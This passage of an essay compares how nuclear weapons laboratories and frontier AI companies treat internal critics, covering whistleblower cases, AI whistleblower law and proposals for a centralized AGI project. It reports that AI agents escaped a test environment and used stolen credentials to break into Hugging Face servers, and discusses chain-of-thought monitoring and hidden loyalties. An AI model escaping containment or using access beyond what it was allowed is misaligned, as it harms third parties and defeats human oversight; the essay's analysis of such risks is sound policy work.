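He worried about the vessels in which the plant would mix the waste. If the mixers were too weak, heavy particles could settle at the bottom. Enough plutonium might collect there to start a chain reaction, or the sludge might trap hydrogen that could later burn or explode. Some vessels would sit in sealed rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was running, so a bad design would be very hard to repair.

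Bechtel wanted to declare the mixing problem solved by the end of June 2010, and part of its fee depended on this. Tamosaitis brought a list of unresolved issues to a meeting on 1 July. The next day, managers removed him from the project and had him leave the site. URS later put him in a basement office with little work. The companies denied retaliating.

Tamosaitis wrote to the safety board, which interviewed 45 people and reviewed about 30,000 pages. In June 2011 the board found that managers at both DOE and the contractor had discouraged staff from reporting technical safety concerns and getting them resolved. It also thought that his removal had sent a message to everyone else on the project. DOE accepted the board's recommendation to improve the safety culture but disputed some of the findings.

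The board could not give him his job back. He had filed a complaint with the Department of Labor in July 2010 to seek that, and after more than a year without a decision he took the case to federal court, where a judge dismissed it. URS laid him off in October 2013. An appeals court revived his case against URS in 2014 and ruled that he could have a jury trial. In August 2015, the company that had bought URS settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

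He was right that the mixing problem was not solved. DOE halted much of the work on the building that would hold the vessels in 2012 and later paid for full-scale mixing tests. This shows that managers had closed the question too early, though not that the original design would have caused an explosion. The safety board got his warning heard within a year. The legal route took five years and ended with a payment rather than his return to the project. Few engineers could wait that long, and the prospect of a jury trial seems to have helped him more than any official's decision.

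### Glenn Walp and Steven Doran

In 2002, Los Alamos National Laboratory hired Glenn Walp, a former head of the Pennsylvania State Police, and Steven Doran to investigate theft and other security problems. They reported that property was missing and that employees had bought goods for themselves with laboratory money. The laboratory fired both of them on 25 November that year, while the FBI was still investigating some of the purchases.

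DOE's inspector general examined the dismissals and in January 2003 called them "incomprehensible". By then the press and Congress had taken up the case, and the laboratory's director had resigned. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, rehired both men as advisers less than two months after dismissing them. Walp later received a $930,000 settlement. Two employees the men had investigated pleaded guilty.

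The inspector general's support helped, but the university rehired the men before the report came out. It was under heavy pressure because it risked losing a contract it had held since 1943. Outsiders could also judge fraudulent purchases more easily than the dispute at Hanford, since few members of Congress can tell whether a mixing vessel will leave plutonium on its floor. The case is therefore better evidence that whistleblowers can win by exposing fraud than that they can win by raising a technical warning.

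### James Doyle's article

James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, had worked there for about 17 years when he wrote an article arguing that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons. He showed it to the laboratory's classification reviewers, who cleared it, and the journal *Survival* published it in early 2013.

Within days, a congressional aide asked about the article, and the laboratory decided that it contained classified information after all. Officials searched Doyle's home computer, docked his pay and reduced his access to classified information. He filed a complaint, which DOE dismissed. In July 2014 he lost his job. The laboratory said it laid him off for lack of funding in his field and that the decision had nothing to do with his writing.

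The timing and the reversed classification are suspicious, but there is no public proof that the article caused the layoff, and funding for his work may really have fallen. The laboratory never had to prove that explanation by "clear and convincing" evidence, because the complaint did not reach that stage.

Part 708 is poorly suited to a case like Doyle's. A journal article isn't a report to an official or an employer, and arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons doesn't reveal a specific danger or a broken law. If officials also decide that the article contains classified information, the exclusion for improper disclosures may apply. An author whose laboratory approved the article can try to show that the disclosure was proper, but can't discuss the supposedly classified material in public. As in Oppenheimer's case, control over classified information let officials act against a critic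 without having to respond to his opinions.

### The "cowboys" of Los Alamos

Los Alamos has also left a public critic alone. In July 2004 its director, Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work after a laser injured a student's eye and two classified computer disks seemed to be missing. Nanos blamed a reckless culture among the scientists, whom he called "cowboys". Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Someone had made inventory labels for them that were never used.

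In *Physics Today* that December, Brad Lee Holian, a physicist at Los Alamos, disputed the charge that the laboratory had a cowboy culture. He compared its accident rates with those of similar institutions and argued that its record was no worse. The laboratory apparently did not punish him, and Nanos left the following May.

Holian had some advantages that Doyle lacked. His figures weren't secret, many colleagues were angry about the shutdown, and he was defending the laboratory's reputation against its own director. His writing also didn't require anyone in Washington to reconsider a weapon or a policy.

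Holian was right to ask for numbers, because one injury and two missing disks can't show that thousands of people are reckless. But accident rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strained backs. A laboratory could have few of these and still be careless with plutonium, where a serious accident might happen once in several decades. His comparison was a good answer to the insult, but it couldn't show whether Los Alamos was safe from the rare accidents that worry the safety board.

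## What happens to internal critics at the companies building frontier AI?

Holian could answer the "cowboy" charge with accident rates that weren't secret. Outsiders usually have less information about the companies that train the most capable AI systems, so they depend heavily on what employees are willing to say. Some employees have lost their jobs or risked a great deal of money after raising concerns. Others have helped change their employers' policies, partly because so few people can do their work.

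### How few companies there are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them without a university partner, and universities produced only one by themselves. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, so the top three accounted for about 44 percent of the list. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and includes some for their citations or historical importance, so fewer companies compete at the very top than appear on the list.

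Computing power is less concentrated than models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. With Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from companies like these.

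Few outsiders can check what the leading companies do. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for only four. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities now struggle to examine, reproduce or contest the systems that private laboratories build. A university that doubts a company's claim about an unreleased model cannot try the experiment itself, as laboratories in three other countries could when Berkeley announced element 118.

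AI researchers still have more possible employers than warhead designers do. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month, so he was able to continue his research at another frontier company after publicly criticising OpenAI.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

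In 2024 OpenAI asked a departing researcher to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. The researcher refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares they had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

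An agreement like this can silence people without the company dismissing anyone. Someone who signs and keeps quiet leaves no record of a dispute, so the public learned of the terms mainly because a few people were willing to risk a large amount of money. It is hard to know how many others had criticisms but accepted the money and stayed quiet.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to do four things:

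- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. That suggests they were afraid, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have punished them.

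In a later, more ambiguous case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern but say almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but the accusation, if true, would justify dismissal.

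### Three dismissals in October 2026

The best-documented dispute began with an accident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

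On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

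A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR or leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about whether the company could monitor the model. They also wrote that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the firings was making colleagues afraid to speak.

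The letter urged OpenAI to keep the reasoning of its advanced models open to inspection. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and a person or another AI can read those words for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had called this a valuable but fragile safeguard, because new training methods could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading.

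The three gave separate accounts of why they had lost their jobs:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
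- **Balesni**, who worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, believed that the three had been fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI disputed this, saying in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe the violations or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face break-in. Its explanation is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of what he was told.

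There are reasons to take the company's explanation seriously. AI companies have real secrets, including security weaknesses that a hostile government could exploit, and people who work with outside evaluators and rival companies have many chances to reveal too much. The accusation against Wang also had no obvious connection to safety. If OpenAI had simply wanted to punish people for helping METR, she would have been an odd choice.

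But OpenAI has made its explanation impossible to check. Applying Brian Martin's double-standard test would require knowing whether the company also dismissed employees outside safety work who kept access they no longer needed or told a contractor more than they should have. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that. Like James Doyle at Los Alamos, the employees can't publish the disputed material to defend themselves. Retaliation is plausible for Korbak, whose alleged offence was part of his assigned work, but the public evidence doesn't establish it for any of the three.

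The firings also don't settle the technical argument about monitoring, because OpenAI could have had good grounds to dismiss all three, or could have treated them badly, whether or not they were right.

### Letters and public resignations

Other employees have criticised the industry and kept their jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter was public, unlike Leo Szilard's 1945 petition, which stalled with General Groves.

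The signatories were probably safer because there were so many of them, since no company could easily dismiss hundreds of its own researchers. The subject also helped, because the letter asked for government action on the whole industry and did not accuse any one employer of hiding a danger. A company worried about its competitors might even welcome that request. The letter is therefore better evidence that employees can discuss the industry's risks than that they can safely challenge a decision by their own managers.

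The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism. In the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) calls this a remarkable show of solidarity. Coxon's colleagues knew his reasons and could say in public that they agreed, whereas Joseph Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos in 1944.

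Curi mentions no punishment of the people who endorsed Coxon. That is encouraging, but the article appeared less than a month after the dispute became public, too soon for slower penalties such as a poor review or a missed promotion to show up. The endorsements make it harder to dismiss the complaints as one person's grievance, though they don't prove that Coxon was right. The colleagues who endorsed Coxon could see much of the same evidence and had something to lose by agreeing.

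### Why scarce researchers have influence

Curi attributes this boldness to a severe shortage of top AI researchers. In 2025, companies competing for a few of them offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. In terms of exit and voice, a leading researcher's exit would hurt the company badly, while the researcher could quickly find another job.

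The article credits researchers with several changes:

- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supported the AI industry, after some researchers had openly criticised the group.
- Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California.
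- Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two had clashed earlier in 2026.

This frustrated some officials in Washington. A source close to the administration told Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The claim that researchers had this influence is more believable because the source meant it as a complaint. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

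It is hard to tell how much of the change came from staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's positions followed from what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were responding to public anger and a series of safety incidents, and that they wanted to shape rules they expected anyway. Employees and executives both had reasons to describe the changes in ways that flattered them. The evidence seems to fit a mixed explanation in which staff pressure made concessions come sooner.

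All of these changes concerned politics or customers. None involved researchers stopping a training run or delaying a model that managers wanted to release, which is where a safety objection would cost a company most. Bargaining power is also uneven, since a company may do much more to keep a scientist whose work improves its models than to keep a programme manager or someone whose main job is finding problems.

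High pay can also make it harder for a critic to leave, because a researcher who quits may lose unvested shares. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, which reduces that loss for them but not for everybody else.

Researchers' influence inside these companies may not last. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to listen to them. One professor interviewed in 2025 expected AI researchers to "become irrelevant" as systems learned to improve themselves.

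### Who chooses to join

That interview comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the best available study of how researchers inside and outside these companies think. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, and most of the others were academics.

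The researchers at frontier companies said they regularly discussed whether AI might soon improve itself faster than people could control. One said that leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. This worry can be easier to voice at a company than at a university, where academics said colleagues might treat someone who took the idea seriously as a crackpot.

Participants at the companies also described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" in powerful AI leave universities to join frontier laboratories. This could help error correction, because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to look for danger. But people who think nobody should build such systems, or that the companies exaggerate what the systems can do, are less likely to apply. The staff may then argue freely about how to build advanced AI safely but seldom hear a good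 case against building it, even if nobody suppresses that case.

Managers also risk little by encouraging general discussion. A manager who enjoys debating what might happen in five years may react differently when an employee says that next week's release is unsafe. The study did not test this, and its sample of 25 was small. The researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part.

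Employees may soon be the only people who can see some of the risks. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of advancing AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. One participant called internal use a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information. If a company never releases a model, customers and independent researchers can't discover its faults, and outsiders may first learn of them from an employee's warning.

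### Companies with few known disputes

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Google employees have signed open letters, and some Google DeepMind staff signed the 2024 letter, but much less is public about how managers there treat individual objections. There is even less evidence on Meta and xAI. The companies' resources are also hard to measure, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes its estimates of computing power as especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta.

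Chinese companies also matter because they produce many of the leading models that anyone can download. The six leading Chinese firms earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and making money, and that few people there expect AI to start improving itself rapidly. Field and colleagues call their international evidence limited, and a remark about companies' goals is weak evidence of what happens to an employee who objects.

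A lack of famous cases is weak evidence of how these companies treat critics, so having the best-known critics doesn't show that OpenAI is the worst employer for them.

### What the law protects

Legal protection depends on where an employee works and what the danger is.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act itself | In force since January 2026 |
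| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific dangers, as well as legal violations | Introduced in Congress in May 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission whistleblower bill | Wrongdoing at companies the commission oversees | Introduced in the House in October 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Applies to the AI Act from August 2026 |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, recommended whistleblower protection and outside evaluation as ways of learning what companies do not disclose. The resulting law, SB 53, sets a high threshold for warnings about danger, which must concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if an employee were certain that a model would seriously injure 40 people, the risk would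 fall below the casualty threshold.

The law also mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have less protection than a colleague on the safety team. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

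The federal proposal would protect more warnings. Its standard, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, resembles the one that already covers government employees and DOE contractors. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government that the company's agents might break out of a test and attack Hugging Face, the warning would probably have met the federal standard. It would probably have failed the test of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because a break-in at one company would be unlikely to cause either. A vaguer warning that AI might one day escape human control could fail both tests.

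In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and an amendment can drop out before then.

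According to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission bill would protect current and former workers who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the commission's jurisdiction. That would include most AI companies. But the bill might not cover warnings about a dangerous model that breaks no rule, which was the gap criticized in the 2024 letter.

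The European directive has the same limit in principle, because it protects reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could be a breach. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, such as when the danger to the public is imminent. It will do little for a researcher in San Francisco, where many of the people who know most about these models work.

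### Outside auditors

An auditor can help a critic by confirming a warning without relying on the critic's word. The three people OpenAI dismissed urged it to keep its promise to embed outside safety monitors in the company. They feared that OpenAI might use their firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI has backed a bill on independent auditing and signed an accord with President Trump in 2026. But unless a law or contract prevents it, a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement once an audit becomes embarrassing.

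Access to documents isn't enough if staff keep quiet, as National Ignition Facility staff did with the contractor that praised the facility's management. A former OpenAI employee whose job was to answer METR's questions says the company dismissed him over how he did that job. Whether or not the dismissal was fair, the next employee in that position has good reason to answer cautiously.

SB 53 does little to protect employees who talk to outside auditors. It protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but a private evaluator such as METR is neither. Lawmakers could add auditors to that list and require companies to state in writing, before an audit begins, any limits on what staff may tell auditors. Employees would then know what they were allowed to say, and a company that later alleged a violation would have to cite a written rule.

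## Would one central AI project hear its critics better than several companies?

A researcher who leaves OpenAI can continue the same work at a rival, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic in 2024. Some policy researchers want to merge the leading companies' work into one central project, which would remove that option. But a merger could also reduce the commercial pressure that gives managers a reason to ignore a warning.

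### Manhattan or CERN

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes the safeguards that such a project would need if the US government ran it, without endorsing the idea. The government might not have to nationalise any company, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the computing power that large training runs need. This would in effect ban such runs elsewhere, but it is uncertain whether a president could do it without Congress or the courts.

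Other proposals borrow from CERN, which many countries fund and govern together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries pool their resources in one civilian project. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then work jointly on safety, and only then build more capable models together.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a smaller merger. Its European laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years and would compete with the American companies instead of absorbing them. Politicians use the label even more loosely. EUbusiness quotes the European Commission's president describing a plan for large computing centres as "akin to a CERN for AI".

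| Proposal | Who runs it | Who may publish | Where a dissenter could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's American project | The US government, with a board created by Congress | Probably few staff, with official approval | A dissent panel or inspector general, but no other American frontier project |
| Brundage's global project | Companies and countries together | Staff, except on the most sensitive methods | An internal whistleblowing process, with few rival employers |
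| Petropoulos and colleagues' European laboratory | Politicians from member countries | Most staff, but far fewer on secure programmes | A partner university or a private company |

### What centralising could do for a critic

If a safety researcher asks for a three-month delay, managers at a company may think the researcher is right but expect a competitor to overtake them in that time. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. Brundage adds that a project far ahead of everyone else could wait, because a small group that cut corners still couldn't catch up.

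Merging would also bring together safety experts who now work for different companies. Brundage wants them to test one another's models, which companies seldom let competitors do before release.

A government project would face public auditors too, including an inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which exposed the hidden overruns at the National Ignition Facility. A private AI company can usually decide how much an outside evaluator sees. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either public auditor has enough technical expertise in AI, and suggests appointing a special inspector general for the project.

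The argument about racing is weaker if the project is racing another country. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, but its leaders still hurried, and they carried on after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate division to track Chinese progress, so that the people building AGI can't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

### Forethought's case against a single project

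The research group Forethought compared the two arrangements in detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concluded, very tentatively, that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The effects on racing and theft are less clear, because China might respond by merging its own efforts, and a single project would probably have better security but attract more serious attacks.

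Forethought also points out that fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Competing companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Without this competition, a few insiders could more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards their own interests. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan faces the same shortage of outside experts. It calls for independent experts on the project's board, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the project may already have drafted most of the companies' employees.

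A well-designed project could include checks, such as limits on its political spending or a rule that many companies may sell services based on its models. Forethought doubts these would last, because they would depend on government policy, which officials could reverse. By contrast, a company can't simply get rid of the rivals that watch it.

Critics of the analysis made several replies:

- **Security:** Several projects are only as safe as the weakest one, and each extra project adds people who might leak or spy.
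- **Speed:** A central bureaucracy would probably slow AI development a great deal. Forethought counted this as a possible cost, but it would be a benefit if safety researchers need more time.
- **Loss of control:** If people are likely to lose control of advanced AI, the care taken by the first project to build it matters more than how many projects there are.

Forethought had anticipated the last point, and said it put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent could reasonably accept much more concentrated power in exchange for a pause. But these replies leave open who would check the project's safety claims once it had no rivals. Slower development would give internal critics more time to make their case, but it wouldn't necessarily give them anyone else to make it to.

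Top researchers would also lose bargaining power. A central project might still need them badly, but a threat to leave is weaker when leaving means giving up frontier work.

Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests, among other options, keeping several companies but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This looks better for critics than a full merger, because the central body could order a pause and there would still be rival employers and experts.

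### Who would hear a complaint in the American project?

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the fullest account of how staff could object. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders regularly, such as every quarter. They would also have to report whenever training compute, adjusted for algorithmic improvements, had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability.

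| Route | Who would hear it | Independence from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | The board, named government officials, and the audit and risk teams | Mixed, since some recipients work inside the project |
| Formal dissent | A panel of three, perhaps internal auditors | Outside the critic's chain of command but inside the project |
| Emergency pause | A designated colleague, then the audit and risk teams, then the board | Little at first, more once it reaches the board |
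| Whistleblowing | An inspector general | Outside the project's management but still inside the government |

Mandatory reports may be the most useful of these, because nobody has to volunteer as a critic. Sending them to several bodies would also make it harder for one official to withhold them, as General Groves did with Szilard's petition. For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC, an alert system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But according to a 1979 description, the National Security Agency had sole authority to transmit the messages, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the same agency could run the AI version, so the project would need a rule that the agency cannot withhold a message.

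The dissent panel follows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. The panel would have to try to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. A surrogate could speak for a critic who wanted to stay anonymous, though on a team of five, colleagues might easily guess who had complained. The critic could appeal the panel's decision, but Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say to whom.

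The emergency pause gives staff much more power than the weapons laboratories' dissent procedures do. Any worried employee could have a training run halted through one designated colleague:

1. The employee would justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within about an hour.
2. If they found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
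3. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present the board with evidence that continuing was safe.
4. The board might need a supermajority to approve it.

If the board had five members and required two-thirds of the votes, approval would take four, so two doubtful members could keep the run stopped. The people who wanted to continue would bear the burden of proof, as the Drell panel recommended for nuclear weapons. A saboteur could misuse the power to pause, but requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. A more cautious version would only let staff request a pause, which might be too slow in an emergency.

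Almost everything then depends on the board. Congress would give it binding authority over training and internal use of the largest models, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. They would then be independent of the project's managers, but less independent of a president determined to beat China.

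If an AI board lost its quorum, as the nuclear safety board did in 2025, nobody could approve the next stage of training. The project would have to stop unless the government changed the rules, and a government that believed it was in a race would be tempted to do so.

Legal protection also has gaps. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government's Office of Special Counsel describes whistleblower protection for people who use dissent channels as "untested." Contractors would struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger" when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover many of the vaguer warnings that California's law leaves out. But the government could still revoke a critic's security clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer's.

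### Who would listen in a European laboratory?

In the blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, a board of politicians, one from each member country, would appoint and could replace the laboratory's director. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid. The board would have no formal external oversight, so an employee who thought the member governments were pushing for an unsafe release would have to go to a parliament, a court or the press.

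Two expert boards would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. The blueprint's governance chapter lists whistleblower protections but does not specify who would receive a report, though this board seems the natural choice.

The Scaling and Deployment Board would be outside the director's authority, which is a good start, but it would help write and enforce the laboratory's safety rules and then audit how well they worked. An employee who thought the rules were too weak would be complaining to some of the people who wrote them. Arthur Compton had a similar double role with the Franck Report.

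### CERN's openness and a weapons laboratory's secrecy

CERN's physicists publish their results, and most don't depend on CERN for a salary. The European blueprint would keep much of this arrangement for its less sensitive research, which partner institutions across the continent would carry out. Work with possible military or criminal uses would go to in-house teams at a secure site, with very little outside collaboration.

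The laboratory would likewise release its models openly at first, then license riskier ones to approved companies, and eventually keep the most dangerous on its own computers. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that extreme capabilities might also require widespread security clearances and more centralisation. As models became more dangerous, fewer people could check them, and those people would depend more on the laboratory for their careers. Secrecy has a good reason, since nobody can recall a stolen model, but it would remove CERN's protections from the work that most needed critics.

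Brundage wants staff to be able to quickly disprove any false claim their leaders make about the project's AI. But he also wants to try dividing up the secrets of how to build it, so that one leaker couldn't reveal them all. Staff who see only their own part, as under the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation, may not know that a claim is false. Brundage concedes that dividing up the secrets may prove "a bridge too far" if it prevents outsiders from trusting the project.

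His partial answer is to keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, but not the whole project. Outside scientists could examine the models on site or through controlled software, but couldn't copy them. That would restore some of the checking that rival companies now do, provided the project couldn't withdraw access from scientists who published bad news.

Brundage also wants to spread decisions more widely than the technology itself. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, and randomly chosen people might make some decisions. They would have no AI careers to protect but would need expert advisers from outside the project to avoid relying on its staff.

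### An inspectorate first?

The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed pairing a CERN for AI with an international inspectorate. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they accepted verifiable rules on safe computing. Frontier training would happen in one facility, and the inspectorate would supervise the sharing of its models. In principle, a worried researcher could then go to the inspectorate, which wouldn't run the project, although the same governments might control both.

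Other critics of the CERN idea want the inspectorate first and doubt that the laboratory is worth building. They think a merger that paused all competing work might improve safety, but that the companies would never agree to it. They also think a new laboratory that only tried to catch up would do little, because the main problem is a lack of enforcement rather than a lack of research. They want governments to agree on firm limits for AI and then set up an agency to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

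This order seems more promising for internal critics, who would keep their choice of employers and gain an outside body to complain to. But inspectors would need a legal right to interview staff in private, and staff would need protection for answering candidly.

Governments took tentative steps in both directions in late 2026. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body.

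On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative to create a joint research laboratory, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit and use public computing power. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

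That is only about 3 percent of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for the first three years. The Centre for Future Generations has cited estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, so the new laboratory may struggle to keep up. But the laboratory adds an institution without closing any. Even if it never builds a leading model, it could employ researchers who have fallen out with an American company, and it might have enough computing power to test some of that company's claims.
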